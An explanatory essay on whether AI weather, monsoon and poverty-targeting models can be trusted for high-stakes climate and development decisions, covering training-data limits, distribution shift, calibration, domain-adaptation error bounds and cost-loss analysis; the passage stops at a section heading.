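# Can AI systems be trusted with high-stakes climate and development decisions, given the limits of their training data?

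## Training data, forecasts and the decisions that depend on them

Governments, weather services and aid agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast storms and monsoon rains, estimate the wealth of villages from satellite images and select people for emergency payments. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn to predict from past examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. These examples, called training data, are often limited for climate and development. Many AI weather models learn from about four decades of records, household surveys do not cover large parts of Africa, and the climate that the records describe is changing. How much these limits matter depends on the decision.

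Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts where a tropical cyclone's centre will be and how strong its winds will be, up to five days ahead. Its forecasters first used AI models in live operations in 2025, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). That October, Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica with winds of 185 mph and killed dozens of people. A week earlier, the forecast models had disagreed about its path, but a new AI model from Google DeepMind correctly predicted both the path and the category 5 strength, the Florida broadcaster WUSF (2025) reported. Forecasters and civil authorities act on the AI's predictions of track and intensity, and errors harm people on the coast. They may die if a storm is missed, or evacuate needlessly after a false alarm and perhaps be less willing to leave next time.

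Indian farmers face a slower decision about when to sow. They need to know when the monsoon will set in locally, meaning the first proper wet spell that is not followed by a long dry spell. A farmer who sows on a false start may lose the crop. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how India's agriculture ministry sent weekly onset forecasts, built partly from two AI weather models, to 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department introduced its own AI-assisted forecasts for 3,196 sub-districts, up to four weeks ahead, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*. Farmers who act on a wrong forecast bear the losses themselves. Irrigation offers some protection, but it reaches only about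 55% of India's sown area, according to Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level*.

When a government uses a model to choose which households receive cash, the households, not the officials, directly bear the losses from its errors. Togo had no register of household incomes when COVID-19 arrived. To extend its emergency cash programme, Novissi, to the rural poor, the government relied on a model that estimated each mobile subscriber's poverty from phone records. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to build the model and then evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). A poor family that the model ranked as better off went without the money.

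### Learning from examples

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each training example pairs an input with a known outcome. In Togo, for example, Aiken and colleagues surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, calculated a poverty measure for each, and matched it to that person's history of phone use. Training measures the gap between the model's prediction and the known outcome for each example (the loss), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average gap. After many rounds, the model can estimate the poverty of subscribers who weren't surveyed.

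For an AI weather model the input is the state of the atmosphere now, and often a few hours ago as well. The outcome is the state some 6 to 12 hours later. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the usual form as

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt the time step and f the change that the model has learned to predict. The program then feeds each result back in as the next input. With a six-hour step, a ten-day forecast takes forty rounds, so an early error has plenty of time to grow.

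The training distribution is the range and frequency of conditions that the training examples represent. Standard training methods assume that new cases will come from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption often fails for data collected over time. A case unlike those in the training data, such as a heatwave hotter than any on record, is called out-of-distribution. The model still produces a number for such a case, but the number alone doesn't show that it is a guess.

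Wu and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to outcomes does not, from concept shift, in which that relation changes. Both probably occurred in Togo, where Aiken and colleagues found that when either the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, accuracy fell by 4–6% and precision, the share of selected people who were truly poor, fell by 10–14%. These declines eliminated nearly all of the method's advantage over simply choosing the poorest areas. Some people had presumably become richer or poorer in the meantime, and the phone habits associated with poverty may have changed too.

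Climate change alters the inputs to AI models, and it can also alter the relations between the variables in their data. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, divided the years 1979–2025 into five periods and compared global monthly averages of temperature, rainfall, atmospheric moisture and pressure-level height in each with those of 1979–1988. The difference grew steadily more significant, though global averages are a coarse measure and can drift while most local weather on most days still has close precedents. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat this as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outputs stays the same, because mass, momentum and energy obey the same conservation laws in any climate. But if a model's data omit greenhouse gases, the relation between the remaining variables can change as the gases build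 up. Beucler and colleagues therefore count explicit inputs for such drivers among the minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling.

The distinction is also hard to draw when new inputs fall outside the range of the training data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in the relation then has no definite value, and nobody can estimate it from data. To tell whether the relation has changed at 50°C, for example, one needs to know what it was at 50°C, and the training data contain no such day. Any confidence about that day has to come from another source, such as physics.

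### What AI weather models take from physics

Physics-based weather models forecast by solving equations of motion and energy from the present state of the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer each time. AI models start from the same kind of information but apply relationships learned from past data, and once trained they run far faster. Wallace Hogsett explains this contrast in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* and regards the two as complementary because their errors differ.

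The AI models nonetheless depend heavily on the physics-based ones. Weather observations are patchy, and a global model needs complete data for every time step. Most AI weather models therefore learn from ERA5, a reanalysis that uses an earlier version of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based model to fill the gaps between past observations and give a consistent gridded history. Beucler and colleagues point out that most AI forecasts also start from conditions that a physics-based system has estimated, and that at lead times of several weeks they often take physics-based forecasts as inputs. If the physics-based models deteriorated, the AI models would too. Newer systems such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather aim to learn directly from observations, though even the observational products they use have physical modelling built in.

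Views differ on how independent the AI models are of physics-based ones. Hogsett calls them "new, independent guidance". Several of the practitioners interviewed for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) took the opposite view, that a model trained on ERA5 is at best an efficient simulation of the physics-based model behind that dataset. Both views are partly right, because two methods can make different errors on a given storm and still share a fault from their common source. For example, ERA5 misrepresents the intensity of tropical cyclones, and Beucler and colleagues find that global AI models predict intensity poorly in a way consistent with that bias.

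Such faults are easy to overlook because researchers often also use ERA5 to score the forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) does this, and acknowledges that its scores don't account for errors in the reanalysis. Repeating some of the comparisons against a different reference gave broadly similar results, but this is only partly reassuring because that reference also comes from a physics-based model.

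Live forecasting adds a small distribution shift. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather, so live forecasts must start from another estimate of the atmosphere, which differs from the states in the training data. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes how this mismatch can grow with each forecast step. Models may therefore perform worse in live use than in tests that started them from ERA5.

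### One number or many

A deterministic forecast gives one value for each place and time, while an ensemble gives many, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the outcome is. Weather centres traditionally produce an ensemble by running a physics-based model repeatedly with small variations. Several AI models now generate an ensemble by adding random inputs to the same starting state.

Suppose a city issues a heat warning when it expects more than 40°C. Of ten forecasts in an ensemble for tomorrow, seven are 37°C and three are 42°C. Their average is 38.5°C, which matches none of the forecasts and is below the threshold, so an official who had only the average would do nothing. But three of the ten forecasts exceed 40°C, giving a 30% chance of dangerous heat. If opening cooling centres costs the city one unit of money and prevents five units of harm when the heat comes, opening them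 is worthwhile whenever the chance of dangerous heat exceeds one in five. At 30%, the city should open them.

The city's reasoning works only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Over a hundred days with a 30% forecast, the heat should arrive on about thirty. If it arrives on fifteen, the true chance is 15% and opening the centres wastes money. If it arrives on fifty, the city is underestimating its danger.

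The average in this example is close to what many AI weather models produce. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that a deterministic model trained to minimise squared error learns to estimate the mean of the possible outcomes. It therefore tends to understate extremes even when it has learned well. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible course of the weather, which may overshoot or miss. Comparing the two confuses a difference in the kind of forecast with a difference in quality, which matters for the dispute over record-breaking heat.

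Ensembles do not guarantee calibrated probabilities. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Indian monsoon and found them generally overconfident. For most forecasts, onset came less often than the stated probability implied. A farmer who took such a forecast literally would tend to sow too early.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, because a forecast that always quotes the historical frequency can be well calibrated and tell people nothing new. Aitken and colleagues set a harder test by comparing AI models with historical odds updated for the fact that the monsoon has not yet arrived. Around 18°N, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will set in during the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no rains by that date can rule out all the earlier dates, which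 raises the chance to 42%. At longer lead times, the AI models alone could not beat this updated estimate. The forecasts sent to farmers combined the models with the estimate.

### Accuracy, reliability and trust

Accuracy is how close a system's outputs come to the truth, usually on average over many cases. Reliability is whether its errors stay within limits that its users know beforehand. A system can be accurate on average and still make errors outside those limits. Forecasters often use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean calibration.

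In *Beyond Point Predictions*, for example, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on satellite images of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries to predict household wealth on a scale from 0 to 100. The model accounted for 75% of the variation in wealth between neighbourhoods, as good as the best earlier work. But the range around each estimate typically had to be 28.7 points wide to contain the true value 90% of the time. Centred on the average neighbourhood, a range that wide runs from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

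The difference would matter to an aid programme with a poverty line at 20 points. Pettersson and colleagues misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13% of those above it when they used only the model's best estimates. They could hold both error rates to 5% using the model's own ranges, but only by leaving more than half of the neighbourhoods unclassified. A further statistical correction can guarantee the error rates, provided that new neighbourhoods resemble those used to compute the correction. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across neighbourhoods, not for any particular one.

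Trusting a system with a decision means acting on its output without checking every case, and people can do this whether or not the system is reliable. They can also trust it for only some cases. For aid, Pettersson and colleagues propose excluding the neighbourhoods that the model places clearly above the cutoff, paying those clearly below it, and sending surveyors to the rest. This is possible because a survey can settle the uncertain cases before any aid is paid. A hurricane forecaster, by contrast, can compare a model with other models and with its past record, but must act before knowing whether the forecast is right.

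### Informing, recommending and deciding

How much trust a system needs also depends on its role in the decision. Some systems inform the decision by describing what is likely, and leave the choice to someone else. Others recommend an action, for example by texting a farmer to sow this week. Others decide, which means their output takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Novissi's phone model came close to deciding. The government set the budget and chose the regions, but within those regions a subscriber's score determined whether they qualified.

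Forecasters at the NHC weigh AI with other guidance and issue the official forecast themselves. Hogsett's answer to whether AI will replace them is a "resounding" no. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2025 the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, an exception to Hogsett's claim that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That result covers only one season, and the NHC still has to combine track, intensity and hazard into a warning that people can act on.

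Aitken and colleagues argue that monsoon forecasts, too, should only inform farmers, because the forecaster does not know enough about them to do more. A 30% chance of a false onset may be too risky for a family that lives off one crop but acceptable to a family that also earns a wage. Replacing the 30% with "onset not expected" makes the choice for both families. Some farmers, though, will accept even a probability without weighing it against what they already know. The ministry partly decides for these farmers when it chooses which forecast to send, and they benefit only if that forecast is better than what they would otherwise have believed.

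## The case that AI is only as good as its data

One objection to trusting AI with such decisions concerns the records from which it learns. In its most careful form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training examples determine how a model behaves only in conditions like those they describe. In other conditions, formulas that fit the examples equally well can give very different answers.
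2. High-stakes cases are disproportionately rare, new or poorly recorded.
3. A model's average accuracy depends almost entirely on common, well-recorded cases, so it would barely change if the model failed in the others.
4. Therefore, high average accuracy does not justify relying on a model in high-stakes cases.

Someone who accepts this argument can still believe that an AI model will forecast a particular hurricane well, but not because the model is accurate on ordinary days.

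Figures for record heat support the third premise. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted 162,751 heat records in 2020 across 244,450 land grid cells, with two readings a day. That is fewer than one reading in a thousand. If a model's error on every one of those record readings grew by 5°C, its average error for the year would rise by less than 0.005°C. Dangerous heat is rarer still, because Zhang and colleagues compared each month with the same month in earlier years, so their count includes unusually mild winter days.

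The second premise has exceptions. The Indian monsoon arrives every year, so decisions about when to sow are high-stakes but not rare. Even so, forty years of records include only forty onsets for any one place. The premise fits disasters better. It also fits much of aid, because households without phones are likely to be poor and are missing from phone records.

### Who holds the view

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an AI weather model on data that excluded the strongest tropical cyclones. The model then underestimated such storms, although its global accuracy hardly changed. In an essay for SIAM News, a magazine for applied mathematicians, they wrote that the model would "confidently predict mild conditions when a catastrophe is approaching".

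The statisticians Zhongwei Zhang and Sebastian Engelke hold a similar view of record-breaking weather. Zhang describes AI models as limited to past extremes "as if they had an implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. Engelke calls them "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset" in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Other researchers dispute this. Wessel and colleagues found no such weakness in AI ensembles, and *Beyond the record* (2026) reports results that "challenge claims that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes".

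Ramit Debnath and Emily Shuckburgh of the University of Cambridge are more concerned with which people the data represent. Shuckburgh says in *Biased artificial intelligence needs human help to avoid harmful climate action* that "no data is clean or without prejudice." Debnath, Creutzig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Harnessing human and machine intelligence for planetary-level climate action* that a model can mislead climate policy if its training data leave out certain regions or periods, and can worsen inequality if it considers only some populations.

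All of these researchers would keep using AI. Zhang and colleagues say AI models need more testing before anyone relies on them alone for early warnings, and recommend running physics-based models alongside them. Debnath and colleagues want people with local knowledge to help choose the data and correct the results.

### A perfect fit that fails

An invented crop shows how the first premise works. In a season averaging 20°C it yields 3.0 tonnes per hectare, and each further degree adds 0.1 tonnes, up to 3.8 tonnes at 28°C. Above 28°C the heat damages the plants, and each further degree takes away 0.4 tonnes. Every season on record was cooler than 28°C. A straight line fits those seasons without any error:

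yield = 3.0 + 0.1 × (temperature − 20)

Then a 33°C season comes. The line predicts 3.0 + 1.3 = 4.3 tonnes, but the true yield is 3.8 − (5 × 0.4) = 1.8 tonnes. A ministry that relied on the line would expect a record harvest and might sell its grain reserves just before farmers brought in less than half the predicted crop.

A curve that turns down at 28°C, one that turns down at 31°C and a line that never turns down all fit the ministry's record of cool seasons perfectly. The ministry could not have found the fault by testing the line on cool seasons it had held back, because the line is right about those too. Thousands more cool seasons or a more flexible model would not have helped either. To choose between the three, the ministry needed harvests from a hotter country, a greenhouse trial or advice from someone who knew how heat affects the plant.

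Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of induction. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that no amount of past experience proves that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Answering that nature has been regular so far relies on past experience again. In the twentieth century Nelson Goodman added that the same observations support contradictory generalisations, as the cool seasons support both the line and the curves. People usually prefer the simplest generalisation, but the simplest one for this crop, the line, is wrong.

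But the problem of induction applies to all knowledge drawn from experience, including physics, so it isn't by itself a reason to distrust AI in particular. People have tested physical laws much more widely than a line fitted to one set of data. Engineers and physicists have confirmed the conservation of energy in furnaces and refrigerators, at temperatures far outside those of any heatwave, so there is good reason to expect it to hold on a 50°C day, even in a city that has never had one. A relation that a model has learned from forty years of local weather lacks this support unless it happens to express the same law.

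### A limit on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much worse a model can do when it moves from the setting where it learned to a new one. Their result covers models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a harvest will fail. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

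Here h is the model, S is the old setting and T is the new one. The left side is the model's error in the new setting, meaning the share of cases it gets wrong. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error in the old setting, which ordinary testing measures.

The second term measures the difference between the settings. Two models of the same type as h may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and half of d is the largest gap in disagreement rates that any such pair can show. When d is large, models that look interchangeable on the training data can give opposite answers in the new setting. Researchers can estimate d before they know any outcomes in the new setting by training a second model to tell the two settings' inputs apart. The more accurately it does so, the larger d is.

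The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model of that type can achieve across the two settings. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the same rule holds in both settings and is among the models under consideration. If λ is large, no model of that type does well in both settings, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that there is then no hope of getting a good result in the new setting by training only on the old one. Concept shift can make λ large, and so can using too simple a type of model, since no straight line fits the invented crop on both sides of 28°C. Measuring λ requires outcomes from the new setting, which are usually missing.

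The proof compares h with that best joint model. In the new setting, the error of h is at most the joint model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate can exceed their rate of disagreement in the old setting by at most half of d. In the old setting, their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these steps gives the formula.

A high limit on a model's error proves little about how often the model will be wrong, as the crop example shows. Suppose a harvest fails when it falls below 2.5 tonnes, which happens above 31.25°C, and each model predicts failure above some temperature t. Past seasons were spread evenly between 20°C and 28°C, and future ones will be spread evenly between 30°C and 34°C. The model with t = 31.25°C is always right, so λ is zero. But the models with t = 28°C and t = 34°C make the same prediction for every past season and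 opposite predictions for every future one, so half of d is 1. The formula therefore guarantees only that a model with a perfect record will be wrong in at most 100% of future seasons. That limit applies both to the model with t = 31.25°C, which will never be wrong, and to the model with t = 34°C, which will miss every failed harvest and so be wrong in 69% of seasons.

The limit is more informative when the settings overlap, but it can still be far above the actual error. If future seasons were to range from 24°C to 32°C, half of d would be 0.5, and the formula would allow an error of up to 50%, while the model with t = 34 would be wrong in about 9% of seasons. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) calls such limits loose because they allow for the worst pair of models, which may not include the one in use. A high limit is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't mean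 the model will fail. A low limit is reassuring only about the average error across the new setting. Models that predict the yield itself rather than a yes-or-no answer need a later version of the theory, which *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes.

### Missing data, unrepresentative data and wrong labels

People who complain about poor training data may mean any of several faults, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

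Data are missing when the record has no examples of some condition, as with the crop above 28°C. Sometimes nobody measured the condition, and sometimes it has never occurred. An organization's own decisions can also create the gap. An aid agency that checks only the households it has paid will never find out about the poor families it turned away, and a model trained on its files will repeat the mistake. Debnath and colleagues list learning from the results of one's own decisions among the causes of bias in AI.

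Data are unrepresentative when they include every condition but in the wrong proportions. Suppose a yield model is trained on 95 irrigated farms and five rain-fed ones. An adjustment that reduces the squared error by 1 on each irrigated farm and raises it by 10 on each rain-fed farm lowers the total error by 45, so training favours it. The modeller can give the rain-fed farms more weight, but with only five to learn from, the model may pick up their peculiarities. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) argues that global weather models favour richer, well-observed regions in this way. That explanation fits datasets with few entries from poor countries better than it fits ERA5, which has values for the whole globe. ERA5's weakness is that fewer measurements support its values in poorly observed regions.

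Labels, the outcomes that a model learns to predict, can also measure the wrong thing. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that ERA5's rainfall comes from the equations of a weather model and not directly from rain gauges. An AI model can match it closely and still be wrong about how much rain fell. Health records have a similar weakness, because access to clinics, testing and definitions of a case all vary. Suppose two districts each have 100 cases of malaria, but clinics record 80 in one and 20 in the other. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will put the risk four times higher in the first district, and a ministry that follows it will send most of the bed nets there.

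Wrong labels are the hardest of these faults to notice. More records of the same kind make the model more precise about the wrong quantity, and a test that uses the same labels won't reveal the error. The remedy is a better measurement. ERA5 records cyclone intensity incorrectly, so the developers of the AI model WeatherNext Cyclones added a global database of historical cyclones to its training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model's forecasts of intensity and track were as good as those that leading operational models made at least a day later, though the database may not be the only reason.

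### Where the slogan goes wrong

Taken literally, the claim that AI is only as good as its data is false, because a model can be more accurate than any of the labels it learned from. If farmers' reports of their yields are typically off by 0.5 tonnes, at random in either direction, the average of 100 reports at the same temperature is typically off by only 0.5/√100 = 0.05 tonnes. Training does something similar when it fits one formula to many noisy examples. But this works only for errors that cancel out. If every farmer overstates the yield by 0.3 tonnes, the model will too, however many farmers report.

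Models can also make up for a gap in one place with examples from another. In 2024 Dubai had a storm with nearly twice the rainfall of any in the training data for that area, and two AI models forecast it well. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the data, because one of the models did much worse after they retrained it with the rainfall in those storms capped. A region's own records can therefore understate how much relevant data a model has. But the storms have to work in the same way. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help the earlier model with tropical cyclones. Patterns in human behaviour may transfer less well than weather, since air obeys the same laws everywhere but a tin roof can be a sign of wealth in one country and of poverty in another.

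Researchers can also supply knowledge that the data lack. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining AI with physical equations, or adding simulated extremes to the training data. Jonathan Weare, a mathematician who worked on the cyclone study, doubts that longer datasets alone will be enough. He told Lerner and Cerf, who were writing for the University of California, that the question is where to place the extra examples. What researchers can add is limited by what they know. A modeller who knows that heat eventually damages the crop can rule out the straight line, but still has to find the temperature at which the damage starts.

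Adding a particular piece of physics also may not fix a particular failure. Sun and Hassanzadeh's cyclone model violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near the centre of storms, whether or not its training had included strong cyclones. The missing balance can't by itself explain why only one version failed on strong cyclones.

The alternatives to AI depend on data too. Physics-based models start from observations, and they represent clouds and other small-scale processes with formulas that scientists have partly fitted to past measurements. They also miss extremes. Wessel and colleagues report that for about two in five of the heat records of 2022, every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble was too cool. People also learn from limited experience. Zhang and colleagues observe that communities prepare for the kinds of disaster they have seen in recent decades, so damage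 tends to be especially great when a disaster follows a long quiet period.

The numbered argument survives these objections because its conclusion is about evidence, not about how AI will perform. Average accuracy can understate how well a model performs where the stakes are high. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that two operational AI models outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. It took a test on cyclones to show this, because the global score could not. Anyone relying on a model in a rare or poorly recorded case needs a reason that applies to that case, such as a test on similar ones, stronger examples of the same process elsewhere in the data, or a well-tested physical law.

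The argument leaves open what to use instead. A ministry that rejects the crop model because its training data includes no hot seasons still has to plan for 33°C, and an adviser whose experience comes from the same cool seasons may be no better able to help.

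## The case for judging AI against the alternatives, and the case for conditional trust

A ministry that refuses an AI forecast still has to base its decision on something, such as an older forecast, a ten-year-old survey or an official's guess. Supporters of the comparative view therefore judge an AI model by whether people decide better with it than with whatever they would otherwise use. A model with large errors can pass this test, but even a very accurate one can fail if it only predicts what people already know.

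In poor countries, the alternative to AI forecasting is often weak. Masiwal and colleagues note that in some cases a one-day forecast in a low-income country is less accurate than a seven-day forecast in a high-income one. Physics-based models need supercomputers and specialists that many weather services can't afford, while a trained AI model can run on a desktop computer. Pedram Hassanzadeh, who worked on both the cyclone study and India's monsoon forecasts, calls such forecasts "a game changer for developing countries" in the University of Chicago's *UChicago team wins funding to develop AI weather forecasts for underserved areas*.

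Some estimates of the gains are very large. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the initiative behind the monsoon forecasts, says in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* that they probably earn farmers over $100 for each dollar the government spends. This is the project's own estimate, given before the team had surveyed farmers to learn how many had read the messages. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana farmers saved USD 560 each through AI forecasts* (2026) reports that an AI forecasting system in the Indian state of Telangana saved some small farmers as much as $560 each, though that is the top of the range, not the average. The same article quotes Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, as saying that developing countries missed the first Industrial Revolution and "cannot afford to miss this one."

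Refusing a useful tool can also lead to deaths and lost income, but these losses are harder to see. If an AI forecast causes a needless evacuation, people know what to blame, but a crop lost because nobody sent the farmer a forecast looks like the result of bad weather. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "missed uses" for benefits that a country forgoes because people distrust AI. It also warns that visible failures destroy trust much faster than successes build it.

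Sometimes the alternative performs better than AI. In Bangladesh, a machine-learning model for finding poor households had an error rate about 20% higher than that of a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from characteristics such as housing and possessions. The World Bank says that a result like this could justify not using the model. Judging AI against the alternatives leads to the same conclusion if the agency can afford the test and carry it out in time.

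Adopting AI may change the alternative it is judged against. An opinion piece, Down To Earth's *The sky we stopped watching* (2026), argues that a free AI forecast takes away a finance ministry's last reason to pay for weather instruments. Future models would then have less data to learn from, and the country would have less to fall back on. This is a prediction about budgets, and confirming it would require evidence of actual cuts after free forecasts arrived. But a comparison based only on current performance misses this risk, because a forecast can improve this year's decisions and still leave the country worse off in ten years.

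### When a forecast is worth acting on

Suppose that protecting a crop against drought costs C, and that protection prevents a loss of L if the drought comes. Acting costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule, and the city with the cooling centres was an example of it. L includes only the loss that action can avoid, so if irrigation would save half of a crop worth 200, L is 100.

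The same reasoning applies to comparing two forecasts over many seasons. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates forecasts of heavy rain a few hours ahead, assigns a cost C to every action, whether or not the event arrives, and a loss L to every event that nobody prepared for. Take a hypothetical district with 10 droughts in 100 seasons, where C is 20 and L is 100. The old forecast predicts 5 of the droughts and gives 10 false alarms, so the ministry acts 15 times and is unprepared for 5 droughts, at a total cost of 300 + 500 = 800. The AI forecast predicts 8 droughts, also with 10 false alarms, so the ministry acts 18 times and is unprepared for 2 droughts. The total cost is 360 + 200 = 560, which is 240 less than with the old forecast.

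But suppose that the two worst droughts cost 400 each, and that only the old forecast predicts them. The total with the old forecast is still 800, because the ministry is ready for both. With the AI, the ministry is unprepared for them, so they cost 800 instead of 200 and the total rises to 1,160. The AI is now the worse choice, even though it still predicts more droughts and gives no more false alarms. The two totals would be equal if each of those droughts cost 220.

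| What the ministry does | Total if every drought costs 100 | Total if the two worst cost 400 each |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Acts on the old forecast | 800 | 800 |
| Acts on the AI forecast | 560 | 1,160 |
| Acts when either forecast gives an alarm | 400–600 | 400–600 |

Even when the AI misses the two worst droughts, a district with no other forecast would save 440 by using it, but a district that gave up the old forecast for it would lose 360. The last row assumes the old forecast predicts both droughts the AI misses, so together they predict all ten. Its total depends on how many false alarms the two forecasts share. If running both costs little, the ministry should keep both, because the old forecast is most valuable in the seasons when the AI fails.

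Averages can hide this kind of failure even when forecast errors are converted into money. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) therefore compares each forecast's implied cost with the actual cost, case by case, before averaging.

### One forecast, different users

A forecast that helps one person can be useless to another. The invented AI gives 18 alarms, of which 8 are right, so the chance of drought after an alarm is about 44%. A farmer who must spend 50 to prevent a loss of 100 should ignore the alarms, because obeying them all would cost him 1,100 over the hundred seasons, compared with 1,000 if he never acted. A farmer who can prevent the same loss for 1 should protect the crop every season, because drought still occurs in 2 of the 82 seasons without an alarm, or about 2.4%. The alarms are useful only to farmers whose protection costs between about 2.4% and 44% of the loss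 it prevents.

The value of an AI weather forecast depends on who uses it and how far ahead it looks. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single AI forecast with an AI ensemble. One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with cost-loss ratios (the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent) between about 0.06 and 0.56. The ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. It suits more people because it gives a probability, and each user can choose how high that probability must be before they act. From the seventh day onwards, neither had any value for predicting unusually strong winds.

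The cost-loss rule adds up money over many seasons, which is reasonable for a ministry but not always for a family. A family that loses its land after one failed harvest can't make up the loss over the next 99 seasons. It may sensibly pay for protection even when the chance of drought is below C / L, which makes the benefits of a forecast difficult to measure. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who responds to a forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield. If the season turns out wet, the farmer will harvest less than they would have with their usual seed, even though the choice was a good one.

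Aitken and colleagues propose checking whether farmers change their decisions after receiving the forecast. They show that such a change indicates a benefit as long as farmers understand the forecast correctly. That condition is important because farmers who believe an overconfident forecast will change their decisions too. A change in behaviour is therefore good evidence of a benefit only if the forecast has already passed a calibration test.

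### Trusting a use instead of a model

People who hold the conditional view would trust an AI model for a particular task, in a place and range of conditions where someone has tested it, while a person watches for signs that it has stopped working. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a model is trustworthy in general. Masiwal and colleagues found that no single model was best for every region and measure of the Indian monsoon, which supports this view.

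Climate emulators are AI models that reproduce the results of a slower model, often a physics-based one. In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) attributes much of their success to researchers being able to compare an emulator directly with the original model and so decide how much to trust it. Suppose a team needs rainfall estimates for 1,000 possible futures but can run the original model for only 30. It can train the emulator on 20 of these runs and test it on the other 10, using futures hotter than any in the training set. Nobody could run that test with weather observations, because the hotter futures haven't happened.

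The comparison shows only how accurately the emulator reproduces the original model. If the original produces too little rain over the Sahel, a perfect emulator will too. And a good result on one task is little evidence that an emulator can be trusted with another. Schmidt reports that emulators trained on ERA5 do well at the short-term forecasts they were designed for, but give widely differing and mostly unreliable results when researchers raise ocean temperatures everywhere by the same amount. He thinks this is because they learn correlations rather than physics. For example, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a model that has learned to rely on this may respond too little to a sudden warming of the sea.

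Test results also go out of date. The World Bank recommends repeating tests throughout a system's use, for instance by surveying a representative sample of the population to check that the people a model selects for aid are poor and those it rejects are not. Togo's phone model lost nearly all of its advantage in about 18 months, so an agency that tested such a model only once could be relying on an outdated result.

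Another way to supervise an AI model is to run it alongside an established one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its AI ensemble alongside its physics-based ensemble since July 2025, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). When the two disagree, forecasters know that at least one is wrong and can look more closely, though agreement doesn't rule out an error that both share.

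The conditional and comparative views lead to different decisions when a model is promising but untested. If the drought district has no forecast, it should start using the AI at once on the comparative view, provided the AI is likely to beat guesswork. On the conditional view, it should first run the model without acting on it. If the AI is as good as the invented figures suggest, the district would suffer avoidable losses of 22 on average during a five-season trial. It may also learn very little, because with a drought in one season out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five seasons will bring none. A sensible trial would therefore use past seasons that were not in the model's training data, or similar districts elsewhere. If neither is available, insisting on a test amounts to rejecting the model.

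### Reasons, appeal and a say

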